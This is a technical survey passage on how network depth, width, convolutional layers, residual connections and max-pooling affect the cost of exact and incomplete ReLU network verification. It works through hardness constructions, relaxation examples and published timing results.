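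Deep networks can have that kind of growth. The function max(2x, 0) − max(4x − 2, 0) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. It needs two neurons, and applying the function again to its output doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten such layers produce 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons, whereas one layer of 20 neurons can produce at most 21.

Many pieces do not by themselves make a network hard to verify, since the output of this zigzag always stays between 0 and 1. Depth does not necessarily make verification hard either. The two-level lattice networks that Ferlez and Shoukry studied use several layers to compute the maximum of several minima of linear functions, yet they can be verified in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed. However, a lattice network may need exponentially more neurons than an ordinary deep network to compute the same function, so converting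 a deep network to this form may not make verification faster.

### Four neurons per layer

The opposite case is a network with few neurons per layer and any number of layers. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (6 October 2026), Bournez, Cohen and colleagues studied such networks with a single input x between 0 and 1. They asked whether some x makes the output exactly 0. In one version of the question, x can be any number in this range. In the other, it must be a number that encodes true and false values, as explained below.

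| Width | Only valid encodings | Every x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Networks of width 1 are easy to verify because each layer passes on a single number and either preserves or reverses the order of its inputs. The whole network is therefore monotonic, so on inputs from 0 to 1 its smallest and largest outputs occur at the endpoints.

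For widths 3 and 4, the difficulty is fitting a whole formula into one input. Bournez and colleagues write the values of the variables as digits of x in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The first digit is 1 when x is between 1/4 and 1/2, and 3 when x is between 3/4 and 1, so the network can use the gap between these ranges to move gradually from one digit to the other. Binary digits would not work, because the first one jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and a ReLU network can't compute a jump.

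The network keeps x in one neuron and a flag p in another, and uses a third for calculations. It checks the clauses one after another:

1. Set the flag to 3/4, after shrinking its old value to at most 1/4 so that earlier results are not lost.
2. Read the first digit of x. If that variable makes the clause true, subtract 3/4 from the flag, unless an earlier digit has already done so.
3. Move the digit to the end of x and repeat step 2 for the next one. After n digits, x is back to its original value.

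For the formula from the previous example, the choice "x₁ true, x₂ false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 7/16:

| Step | x | p |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7/16 | 0 |
| Open clause 1 | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Read x₁ (clause is true) | 13/16 | 0 |
| Read x₂ | 7/16 | 0 |
| Open clause 2 | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Read x₁ | 13/16 | 3/4 |
| Read x₂ | 7/16 | 3/4 |

The output is 3/4 because the second clause is false. If both variables are true, x is 5/16 and the output is 0. The number of layers grows in proportion to m·n, but the width stays at three.

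A verifier has to consider every x, however, and an x with other digits could produce a false 0. The fourth neuron prevents this. It stores the result of applying the following function n times to x:

- 4x − 1 if x is at least 1/4 and below 1/2
- 4x − 3 if x is at least 3/4
- 1 otherwise

Each application removes the first digit if it is valid and otherwise sends the value to 1, where it stays. After n applications, the result is 0 only for the 2ⁿ valid encodings. The network adds this result to the number of violated clauses.

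This function also jumps, at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network has to replace each jump with a steep slope of width ε. The slopes create some false zeros, but only very close to shorter encodings, which a separate part of the network converts into valid ones. If the formula has no solution, the final output is at least 1/2 for every x. Promising that the minimum is either 0 or at least 1/2 therefore doesn't make the problem easier.

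The proof mistakenly uses 16 as the most that each digit reading can magnify an error in x, although its estimate for the flag is 32. Adding up the errors step by step still gives less than the total used in the proof whenever m·n is at least 2, so the mistake does not affect the theorem.

### Relaxing a whole layer at once

The hardness results apply to every exact method. Another way to compare depth and width is to ask when a relaxation is exact without branching. The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, whereas a multi-neuron relaxation describes the joint behaviour of several ReLUs in a layer. In principle, a multi-neuron relaxation could cover the entire layer with the smallest convex set that contains all the layer's true values.

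Even this is not enough for a complete verifier. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that the error can be arbitrarily large however many neurons of a layer the relaxation handles together. A small version of their example has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons in its first layer:

- u₁ = max(x + 1, 0)
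- u₂ = max(x, 0)

The next layer computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 0.5|, which takes four ReLUs. As x rises, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The true minimum of the output along this path is 0.5. But any convex set that contains the path also contains (1, 0.5), halfway between its ends, where the output is 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot remove this point later.

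With only one hidden layer, the problem does not arise, because a linear output has the same minimum over the convex set as over the true values. The problem therefore depends on depth rather than width, but width determines how hard the relaxation is to compute. A method that handles k neurons jointly is certain to match the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation only if k is at least the width of the layer. Computing that relaxation for a wide layer would also solve the one-layer problem of Sälzer and Lange, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every network unless P equals NP.

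Relaxing several layers together does not remove the barrier unless the relaxation covers every layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved this for any fixed share of the layers below 100% by inserting extra layers that only copy their inputs. Adding neurons to the network can make the layer-by-layer relaxation exact, but their general construction requires the exact output range, which the verifier is meant to compute.

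Branching is the more practical remedy. In the example, splitting at x = 0 leaves two straight segments, and the relaxation is exact on both. A verifier with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation can stop splitting once the true values in every layer form a convex set, even if some neurons are still unstable. In the worst case, this verifier needs no more subproblems than one that treats neurons separately, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer. However, each subproblem can take much longer to solve, especially when layers are wide.

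### From worst cases to trained networks

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, a companion to the paper on narrow networks, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) give a different proof that verification is NP-complete at width 4, in which a network simulates a computer program. They conclude that verification time grows faster than any polynomial with depth but not with width. This follows if P and NP differ and the number of inputs is fixed. If the number of inputs can grow, the one-layer result contradicts it.

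The condition matters even for small networks. The base network in PCAMNIST has ten inputs and layers of 25 neurons. With ten inputs, one such layer can create at most about 7.1 million regions, compared with 33.6 million combinations of neuron states. The polynomial bound therefore hardly improves on trying every combination. The bound is more useful for networks with two or three inputs, such as some controllers.

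The hard networks are also very different from trained ones. For a formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses, ε in the width-4 proof is 4⁻⁹⁷²², or about 10⁻⁵⁸⁵³, and the network needs weights of about 1/ε. The largest number in standard 64-bit arithmetic is about 10³⁰⁸, so ordinary verifiers couldn't load the network. If the network has a single input stored in 32 bits, a computer could test all 4.3 billion possible values.

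*Iterated Narrow Networks* describes its result as consistent with reports that depth is the main factor in how long exact verifiers take, but adds that a worst-case analysis does not explain how solvers behave on trained networks. The slowdowns measured in earlier sections are therefore separate evidence, which the theorems do little to strengthen or weaken.

The earlier limit of 2^k combinations for k unstable neurons better reflects how verifiers work, and it doesn't depend directly on depth or width. The weights and the perturbation radius determine whether adding layers or adding width raises k more, and none of these theorems covers typical trained weights.

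## How do convolutional layers change the cost?

Convolutional layers usually contain far more neurons than dense ones, so an exact verifier may have more neurons to split. But each neuron depends on only a few inputs, which makes bounds faster to compute and can leave a smaller share of neurons unstable. Which effect is larger depends on the network. No published experiment seems to compare exact verification times for dense and convolutional networks that are otherwise alike.

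### A convolution as a sparse matrix

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over an image and computes one neuron at each position. Take a 2 × 2 filter with weights a, b, c and d, and an image of 3 × 3 pixels. The filter fits in four positions, so the layer has four neurons. With the pixels numbered row by row, its weight matrix is:

| Neuron | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ |
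|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | 0 | c | d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | a | b | 0 | c | d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a | b | 0 | c | d | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a | b | 0 | c | d |

A dense layer with four neurons would have 36 independent weights. Here only 16 entries are non-zero, and they share four values. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the same construction for a 3 × 3 filter on a 4 × 4 image, where 36 of the 64 entries are non-zero.

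On larger images, nearly all entries are zero. The table shows the larger of two digit classifiers that Bunel and colleagues tested in 2020. Both convolutional layers use 4 × 4 filters with a stride of 2, so the filter moves two pixels at a time. The counts are calculated from the layout and exclude biases.

| Layer | Neurons | Learned weights | Non-zero matrix entries | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
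| Convolution, 16 filters | 3,136 | 256 | 46,656 | 98% |
| Convolution, 32 filters | 1,568 | 8,192 | 346,112 | 93% |
| Dense | 100 | 156,800 | 156,800 | 0% |
| Output | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

The network has 4,804 ReLUs and about 166,000 learned weights. A dense network with one hidden layer and the same number of weights would have only 209 ReLUs. Two networks with equal parameter counts can therefore have very different numbers of ReLUs for a verifier to handle.

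A convolution is linear, so only the ReLUs that follow it need a relaxation. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) measured the time spent on each layer type in VGG19, a large image classifier, at a very small perturbation. The convolutional and dense layers took little time, while the ReLU and max-pooling layers took most of it.

The extra neurons lengthen the search only if they are unstable, as *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) also points out.

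Many neurons in a convolutional layer are also nearly redundant, because the same filter produces similar values on similar neighbouring pixels. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) uses this similarity to merge neurons. On three CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers each, about 10% of the neurons remained on average. In one layer, roughly the same number of neurons remained in all three networks, although the layer's original size differed between them.

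### Fewer inputs per neuron

At initialisation, the weights of a neuron with n inputs typically have a standard deviation of about 1/√n. If they follow a normal distribution, their average absolute value is √(2/π)/√n. When every input can move by ε, the neuron's value can move by ε times the sum of its absolute weights, which is about

ε · n · √(2/π)/√n = ε · √(2n/π)

For a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels, this gives:

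- a neuron with a 4 × 4 filter (n = 16): ±3.2ε
- a dense neuron (n = 784): ±22.3ε

The dense neuron's range is seven times as wide as the convolutional neuron's. Interval bounds are exact in the first layer, so the difference comes from the true ranges, not from loose bounds. It affects the search because a wider range is more likely to include zero.

Suppose the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 everywhere in the image and all biases are zero. Both kinds of neuron then have typical values of about 0.5, because the 1/√n scaling compensates for the number of inputs. At ε = 0.02, about 10% of the convolutional neurons and 63% of the dense ones are unstable. The convolutional layer in the table would have about 320 unstable neurons, compared with about 126 in a dense layer of 200. A dense layer would need roughly 500 neurons to have as many unstable ones as the convolutional layer.

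Trained networks can differ a lot from this estimate. In a digit image, many filter positions also cover only black pixels, where the neuron's value equals its bias, so whether those neurons are stable depends on their biases.

From the second layer on, fewer connections also make interval bounds tighter. In this network, at most 64 paths (four filter positions times 16 filters) connect a pixel to a second-layer neuron. If both layers were dense, there would be 3,136. For random weights without ReLUs, the tightness formula from earlier gives about 0.16 for 64 paths and 0.022 for 3,136.

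The number of inputs grows again in later layers, because each filter reads every channel of the previous layer (a channel is the grid of neurons that one filter produces). A k × k filter on c channels has k²·c inputs. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, measured how much interval bounds widen per layer in an untrained convolutional network with seven layers. They used a common initialisation with slightly smaller weights than in the calculation above:

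| Inputs per neuron | Layer type | Growth in interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | convolutional | 1.30 |
| 576 | convolutional | 6.00 |
| 1,152 | convolutional | 8.48 |
| 32,768 | dense | 45.25 |

The growth in bound width rises with the square root of the number of inputs. The formula includes a factor of 1/2 for every layer except the first, because a ReLU halves the interval width on average. The dense layer near the end of this network widens the bounds far more than any of its convolutional layers. These figures measure only the computed width, not how much of the growth is looseness.

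### Cheaper bounds

Sparse connections also reduce the work of backward substitution in CROWN and DeepPoly, because a program can skip the zero entries in the weight matrix. The number of non-zero entries determines the number of multiplications (*A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution*, 2024). *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) describes another option, in which the image is unfolded into the overlapping blocks that the filter covers. This turns the convolution into an ordinary matrix product.

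Müller and colleagues track the set of neurons that each substitution can involve, which they call the dependence set. In a convolutional layer, this set is a block. If the block is W neurons wide and the layer has filter size f and stride s, the block in the previous layer is (W − 1)·s + f neurons wide, ignoring the image border.

A neuron in the second layer of the digit classifier depends on a block that is 4 neurons wide in the first layer and (4 − 1)·2 + 4 = 10 pixels wide in the image. The block covers 100 of the image's 784 pixels. Substituting through the first layer takes 256 · 16 = 4,096 multiplications per neuron, or about 6.4 million for all 1,568 neurons. Multiplying full matrices would take 3.9 billion, about 600 times as many.

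This advantage shrinks with depth, because the block of pixels that each neuron depends on grows until it covers the whole image. A neuron in a later dense layer depends on every pixel from the start, although the verifier can still skip the zeros in the convolutional filters it passes through.

Müller and colleagues timed DeepPoly on a CPU and their own version, GPUPoly, on a GPU. Both are incomplete verifiers, so the times cover computing bounds but no search.

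| Digit classifier | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly, median in 2020 | GPUPoly, median in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 500, dense | 3,010 | ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms |
| ConvBig | 48,000 | certified | 12 s | 0.54 ms |
| ConvSuper | 88,000 | ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms |

ConvBig has 16 times as many neurons as the dense network, but DeepPoly took only 1.4 times as long on it. By the L²n³ formula, making the dense layers 16 times as wide would multiply the work by about 4,000.

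GPUPoly took about 500 times as long on ConvSuper as on ConvBig, although ConvSuper has less than twice as many neurons. Training probably explains much of this gap. GPUPoly stops work on a neuron once the neuron's bounds show it is stable, and certified training tends to make many neurons stable. DeepPoly completes every substitution, so its times better reflect the effect of the layers themselves.

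### Four times as many filters

The second digit classifier that Bunel and colleagues tested has the same layout as the one above, but with a quarter of the filters and a dense layer of 50 neurons instead of 100.

| | Smaller network | Larger network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters in the two convolutional layers | 4 and 8 | 16 and 32 | 4 |
| ReLUs | 1,226 | 4,804 | 3.9 |
| Non-zero matrix entries | 53,396 | 550,568 | 10.3 |
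| Time per linear program in 2020 | 0.17 s | more than 2 s | more than 11 |

The time per linear program rose much faster than the number of ReLUs. One likely reason is that the second convolutional layer has four times as many filters, each reading four times as many channels, so it has 16 times as many connections. The total number of non-zero entries rose by about as much as the time, but this may be a coincidence, because the paper's other figure for the time, more than 5 seconds, would make the ratio of times about 29.

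Bunel and colleagues describe the growth in solving time as exponential, but two networks are too few to show that. Their results also don't isolate the effect of the number of filters on the total time, because they tested the smaller network at radii from 0.11 to 0.14 and the larger, more robust one at radii from 0.14 to 0.175.

The best verifier also depended on network size. On the smaller network, BaBSR was faster than a MILP solver on easy properties but slightly behind on the hardest ones. On the larger network, BaBSR was ahead throughout. Bunel and colleagues suggest that BaBSR's splitting rule becomes less reliable after many splits, and the slower linear programs on the larger network left time for fewer splits.

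Newer verifiers avoid this bottleneck with bound propagation, which by 2021 took under half a millisecond per subproblem on the similarly sized Base network.

### Splitting neurons in a sparse layer

Bunel and colleagues found that splitting a neuron in the sparsest layer often improves the lower bound less than splitting one elsewhere. BaBSR therefore does not split neurons in a large convolutional layer with small filters until the scores of all other neurons are low. Bunel and colleagues consider the scores unreliable at that point and recommend another rule, such as picking neurons at random with a preference for less sparse layers.

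The small number of connections is a plausible explanation. In the larger digit classifier, a first-layer neuron feeds at most four positions in the next layer, each with 32 filters, so fixing its state can directly tighten the bounds of at most 128 of the 1,568 neurons there. In a dense network, it could affect all of them. The narrow ranges in the first layer also keep each neuron's relaxation gap small, so removing that gap helps less.

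The first layer contains 65% of this network's ReLUs, so most of the possible splits may help little. But many small gaps can add up to an error large enough to keep the bound below zero, and the verifier may then need a long series of splits to remove them. Bunel and colleagues give no figures on how often this happens.

### Convolutional and dense networks on the same task

The two adversarially trained digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified allow a rough comparison. The convolutional one has the same layout as Bunel's larger network.

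| | Convolutional | Dense, 2 × 200 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 4,804 | 400 |
| Unstable (mean) | 546 (11%) | 55 (14%) |
| Subproblems, median | 0 | 0 |
| Subproblems, 95th percentile | 3,529 | 3 |
| Mean time in 2017 | 135.74 s | 3.69 s |
| Test error | 0.96% | 4.02% |

The convolutional network has ten times as many unstable neurons, mainly because it has 12 times as many neurons overall. The share that are unstable is similar in both networks. Most images needed no search on either network. The difference in mean time comes largely from a minority of hard images, which needed far more subproblems on the convolutional network.

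The two networks differ in more than layer type. The dense network makes four times as many errors, and one with the same accuracy as the convolutional network might have to be larger. The dense network was also trained on stronger attacks, with a radius of 0.15 instead of 0.1, and with a penalty on large weights only in its first layer. Training can matter more than layer type, since the same convolutional layout was slightly faster to verify than the dense network after certified training.

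In another experiment, they separated the effect of sparsity from that of the number of neurons. They took a dense network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, set its smallest weights to zero, and rescaled the others to keep the sum of absolute weights in each layer the same.

| First-layer weights removed | Output-layer weights removed | Test error | Mean time in 2017 | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
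| 0% | 0% | 4.18% | 312.4 s | 16.45% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.22% | 196.0 s | 10.65% |
| 80% | 25% | 4.22% | 69.7 s | 3.23% |
| 90% | 25% | 4.93% | 22.2 s | 0.79% |

Removing 80% of the first-layer weights cut the mean verification time by more than three quarters, with almost no loss of accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues had expected a benefit because zeros make the MILP smaller and can reduce numerical problems. This result supports the idea that sparse connections speed up verification, but the removed weights do not form the regular pattern of a convolution. The experiment also did not measure the effect of the extra neurons that convolutional layers usually add.

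*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) comes closer to a fair comparison of layer types. It trained two dense digit classifiers and a small convolutional one in the same way, with 16 random initialisations each. However, it reports how many images incomplete verifiers could prove robust, not exact verification times. The earlier GDVB trial on layer type, which kept the number of neurons fixed, also counted settled properties instead of measuring time.

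### Stride, filter size and number of filters

There also seems to be no controlled study of how stride, filter size or the number of filters affects exact verification time, but their effects on the size of the problem are easy to calculate. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time in the first layer of the larger digit classifier. In these calculations, the next layer keeps its 4 × 4 filters, and the 8 × 8 filter has enough padding (extra zeros around the image) to keep the same number of positions.

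| First layer | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Range at initialisation | Inputs per neuron in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 3,136 | 16 | ±3.2ε | 256 |
| Stride 1 | 11,664 | 16 | ±3.2ε | 256 |
| Stride 4 | 784 | 16 | ±3.2ε | 256 |
| 8 × 8 filters | 3,136 | 64 | ±6.4ε | 256 |
| 32 filters | 6,272 | 16 | ±3.2ε | 512 |

A larger stride reduces the number of neurons without widening their ranges or requiring max-pooling, but it makes the dependence sets grow faster. With 4 × 4 filters, the sets for three successive layers are blocks 4, 10 and 22 neurons wide at stride 2, compared with 4, 7 and 10 at stride 1. Larger filters widen the ranges, so more neurons are likely to be unstable. Extra filters add neurons and give each neuron in the next layer more inputs.

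## How do residual connections change the cost?

A residual connection adds no 0/1 variables, and it adds only a little time and memory to each round of bound propagation. Linear bounds pass through it without losing precision, but interval bounds can become much looser. Exact verifiers have proved properties of residual networks with more than 280,000 ReLUs, but no published experiment seems to compare their running times on residual and plain networks of equal depth and width.

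### A sum of two paths

Residual networks, or ResNets, are built from residual blocks. Each block computes y = x + f(x), where f usually consists of two or three layers with ReLUs between them. The input x reaches the sum both through f and directly through the skip connection.

As Tjeng and colleagues point out, the skip connection is linear. A MILP therefore needs only one equation for each entry of the sum y. Many designs apply another ReLU after the sum, but a plain network would usually have one there too.

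The sum can still affect the search, because some methods bound it loosely. Suppose x is a number between −1 and 1, and f(x) = −x/2. Then y = x + f(x) = x/2, so the true radius of y is 0.5. Interval bound propagation adds the radius of x to the radius of f(x) and gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, because it allows x = 1 together with f(x) = 0.5, although f(1) is −0.5. Linear bounds keep x as a variable, so they simplify x − x/2 to x/2 and give the exact radius of 0.5.

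The interval error compounds like the earlier ones. After k such blocks, the true radius is 0.5^k and the interval radius is 1.5^k, so after ten blocks the bounds are 59,049 times too wide. If f(x) were x/2 instead, nothing would cancel, and the interval radius of 1.5 after one block would be exact.

If the residual branch f multiplies the interval radius by g, the whole block, x + f(x), multiplies it by 1 + g. With g = 0.1, ten blocks widen the interval by a factor of only 2.6. But in the untrained network that Shi and colleagues measured, a single convolutional layer with 576 inputs per neuron widened intervals by a factor of 6. Two such layers in f would give g = 36, and the skip connection would raise the block's factor from 36 to 37.

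Unstable ReLUs inside f do not stop linear bounds from using the skip connection. Take y = x − max(x, 0), which ranges from −1 to 0 for the same x. Intervals give −2 to 1. CROWN places the ReLU between the lines αx and (x + 1)/2, which gives:

- y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2, which is at least −1
- y ≤ x − αx = (1 − α)x, which is at most 0 if α = 1

Both limits are exact, but only with the right α. With α = 0, the upper limit would be 1. In larger networks, unstable ReLUs still loosen linear bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) notes this for networks with arbitrary skip connections.

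### How the two paths merge

CROWN works backwards, so it meets the sum before it meets f. Suppose it has already written the bound it wants as a linear function of y with coefficient matrix A. It then handles the block in three steps:

1. Keep a copy of A for the skip connection.
2. Substitute backwards through f, which turns A into a new coefficient matrix A′ for x.
3. Add the two matrices. The bound is now a linear function of x with coefficients A + A′.

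In the first example, A is 1 and A′ is −1/2, so the merged coefficient is 1/2. The verifier has to add the coefficients before it substitutes the limits of x. If it computed a range for each path and then added the ranges, it would get 1.5 again.

Merging also prevents repeated work. A chain of ten blocks has 2^10 = 1,024 routes from the output back to the input, because each block has two paths. The verifier goes through each layer only once if it waits until both paths have arrived at x before continuing. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extends this kind of propagation to general network graphs, where each node stores coefficients for the lower and upper bounds and passes them to all the nodes that feed it.

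Residual connections add little time. For dense layers of n neurons, adding two n × n matrices takes n² operations, whereas multiplying by each weight matrix in f takes about n³. With 1,000 neurons, that is a million operations compared with a billion. The total is still of order L²n³. If the verifier keeps its old neuron bounds and recomputes only the output bound, it adds just n numbers per block.

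Memory can matter more, because the verifier has to keep the copy of A until it finishes substituting through f. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, a full matrix of 32-bit numbers takes about 1.1 gigabytes, and the verifier may need one for each of the two bounds.

Convolutional blocks need much less, since most coefficients are zero. If f consists of two 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 1, a neuron in y depends through f on a 5 × 5 window of positions in x. The skip connection uses only the position at the centre of that window, so merging the paths does not enlarge it. Müller and colleagues designed their GPU algorithms to compute only the entries that convolutional and residual layers need.

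Bounding a large residual network can still take a long time. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested residual networks with 18 or 34 layers and up to almost a million neurons. Even without branching, DeepPoly took around 29 hours for one image, and around 41 hours for one on an 18-layer network at a radius of 8/255. GPUPoly is far faster and equally precise. The 29 hours are probably due more to the size of the networks than to their skip connections.

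### Exact results on residual networks

Tjeng and colleagues verified a large residual network exactly with their 2017 solver. The network has nine convolutional layers in four blocks, followed by dense layers of 4,096 and 1,000 neurons. The table compares it with a small convolutional network on the same CIFAR-10 images. Both networks had certified training.

| | Residual, radius 8/255 | Small convolutional, radius 2/255 |
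|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 107,496 | 6,244 |
| Unstable (mean) | 1,906 (1.8%) | 371 (5.9%) |
| Subproblems, mean | 41 | 196 |
| Subproblems, 99th percentile | 1,339 | 4,166 |
| Mean time in 2017 | 15.23 s | 22.41 s |
| Undecided images | 0.31% | 0.36% |
| Test error | 72.93% | 39.14% |

The residual network took less time to verify, even though it has 17 times as many ReLUs and was tested at four times the radius. This may be because training for the larger radius produced a network that misclassifies almost three quarters of unaltered images. The shorter time is therefore weak evidence that skip connections make verification easier.

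In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) later tested residual networks from the competition and the ERAN collection. They ran α,β-CROWN on a GPU with a limit of 300 seconds per property. They left out properties known to be false, so the times below are for proofs. The last row shows a convolutional network without skip connections.

| Network | Training | Activation layers | ReLUs | Proved | Mean time in 2023 (s) |
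|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-A, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 8 | 11,364 | 32 of 32 | 40.16 |
| ResNet-B, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 8 | 11,364 | 28 of 29 | 28.08 |
| ResNet-4B, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 10 | 14,436 | 29 of 30 | 39.25 |
| Medium ResNet, CIFAR-100 | adversarial and certified | 10 | 55,460 | 20 of 24 | 22.96 |
| Large ResNet, CIFAR-100 | adversarial and certified | 10 | 286,820 | 21 of 24 | 14.29 |
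| SkipNet, digits | certified | 6 | 71,650 | 26 of 31 | 38.66 |
| ConvBig, digits | certified | 6 | 48,064 | 26 of 29 | 43.34 |

ResNet-A and ResNet-B have the same number of layers and ReLUs. ResNet-4B has two more activation layers and 27% more ReLUs than either, but its mean verification time lies between theirs.

The large CIFAR-100 network has five times as many ReLUs as the medium one in the same number of activation layers. α,β-CROWN proved one more property on the large network and took less time on average. These results do not show that extra width speeds up verification, because the average times cover only solved properties, and some properties come from the competition, whose CIFAR-100 benchmark selects problems by difficulty.

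Zhou and colleagues published newer results in 2024, on 200 competition problems each for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They compared versions of α,β-CROWN with different cutting planes:

| Method (2024) | CIFAR-100: proved | Mean time (s) | TinyImageNet: proved | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-CROWN | 119 | 15.48 | 135 | 28.87 |
| With cuts from a MILP solver | 119 | 19.32 | 134 | 31.60 |
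| With cuts from settled subproblems | 125 | 12.74 | 140 | 13.84 |
| Most that could be true | 168 | | 157 | |

Cuts from a MILP solver had helped on the much smaller OVAL networks but did not help on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, probably because the solver may not find any cuts on such large networks before time runs out. Cuts from settled subproblems, which do not need a MILP solver, helped on both datasets. Even so, up to 43 true properties remained unproved on CIFAR-100 and up to 17 on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-100 counts combine networks of different sizes, so they cannot be used to update the comparison between the medium and the large network.

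### Removing the skip connections

Some verifiers accept only sequential networks, in which each layer feeds only the next one. Zhong and colleagues convert residual networks into this form without changing the outputs in the region being verified. Their method adds neurons that are always on, which carry each residual block's input past the ReLUs in the layers that the connection skips.

The block y = x − max(x, 0) shows how this works. With x between −1 and 1, a sequential network can use two neurons:

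- a = max(x, 0)
- b = max(x + 1, 0)

Since x + 1 is never negative here, b equals x + 1, and the next layer recovers y as b − 1 − a. The network has one more neuron but still only one unstable neuron, so there are no extra states to search. But the matrices to process are larger, and the conversion also turns convolutions into dense layers, which can take longer to compute.

To offset this, Zhong and colleagues then remove most of the stable neurons. They delete those that are always off. For those that are always on, they multiply the incoming and outgoing weights into a single matrix and replace the neurons with one always-on neuron for each neuron in the next layer. They start at the last hidden layer, where the next layer is small. If the network has ten outputs, 1,000 always-on neurons in that layer become ten.

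| Network | ReLUs left (mean) | Proved | Mean time in 2023 (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-A | 4,655 | 32 of 32 | 29.96 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-B | 4,426 | 29 of 29 | 20.54 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-4B | 7,607 | 29 of 30 | 30.84 | 1.3 |
| Medium ResNet | 2,395 | 21 of 24 | 9.32 | 2.5 |
| Large ResNet | 7,207 | 22 of 24 | 5.68 | 2.5 |
| SkipNet | 7,019 | 29 of 31 | 22.35 | 1.7 |
| ConvBig | 3,251 | 28 of 29 | 26.16 | 1.7 |

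The two CIFAR-100 networks gained most and also lost the largest share of their neurons. The large one kept fewer ReLUs than ResNet-4B, although it started with 20 times as many. This may help explain why α,β-CROWN was faster on it even before the reduction.

Most of the speedup probably comes from removing stable neurons, which also works on networks without skip connections. ConvBig has no skip connections and gained about as much as SkipNet, so the speedups do not show that skip connections had been slowing the verifier down.

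The reduction to a sequential network also lets more tools run. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier, crashed on the original SkipNet but could process the sequential version, though it proved only one of the 31 properties. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, PRIMA timed out on every property at 2,000 seconds before the reduction. Afterward it proved 10 of 24 properties on one network and 11 of 24 on the other. Zhong and colleagues also tried Venus, Debona, nnenum and PeregriNN, which support only some architectures, and report that the reduction let such tools handle more networks.

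### Residual and plain networks of equal size

SkipNet and ConvBig come closest to a timed comparison of networks with and without residual connections. Both classify digits, have six activation layers and underwent the same type of certified training. Before the reduction, α,β-CROWN proved 84% of the properties on SkipNet and 90% on ConvBig, with slightly shorter times on SkipNet. But SkipNet has 49% more ReLUs, and the properties may differ in their images and radii. The gap in proved properties is also only a few out of about 30, so it could be due to chance.

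*Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) does compare networks of the same size. All have five hidden layers of four neurons, and some also have skip connections from the first layer to the third and from the second to the fourth. Over ten trials on each of four functions, the networks with skip connections had more linear regions on average, before and throughout training. This surprised the researchers, because the upper limit on the number of regions is the same with or without skip connections. More regions could mean more cases for an exact verifier to check, but as with the zigzag function, many regions do not by themselves make a property hard to prove. The experiment did not measure verification time.

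Residual and plain networks of equal size may also differ in whether the property holds. *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024) trained networks to reconstruct a signal from a small number of measurements, with a skip connection between the first layer and each hidden layer. These connections were critical to the network's correctness in all but the easiest settings. A plain network of the same size might violate the property, so the verifier would be searching for a counterexample instead of a proof. A fair comparison would need the same radius for both networks, properties that hold on both, and the same batch normalization, since many residual networks use it.

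Converting a residual network to sequential form does not change the function it computes. Timing a verifier on both versions, before removing any stable neurons, would therefore show how much time handling the skip connections adds, without any retraining. Zhong and colleagues give times only for the original and the fully reduced networks. Testing whether training with skip connections produces fewer unstable neurons would still require training both types of network several times.

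## How does max-pooling change the cost?

Max-pooling gives an exact verifier more cases to search. A 2 × 2 pool needs up to four 0/1 variables, while average pooling or a convolution with a larger stride needs none. The effect on running time is mostly inferred from these counts, because no published experiment seems to have timed an exact verifier on networks that differ only in how they pool. The effect of the choice of relaxation has been measured, and in one test a better relaxation more than doubled the radius that an incomplete verifier could prove.

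### One 0/1 variable per input

A max-pooling layer slides a window over each channel and outputs the largest value in it. With a 2 × 2 window and a stride of 2, each output is y = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), and the layer has a quarter as many outputs as inputs. Once the verifier fixes which input is largest, y equals that input, so each output has four linear cases, compared with two for a ReLU.

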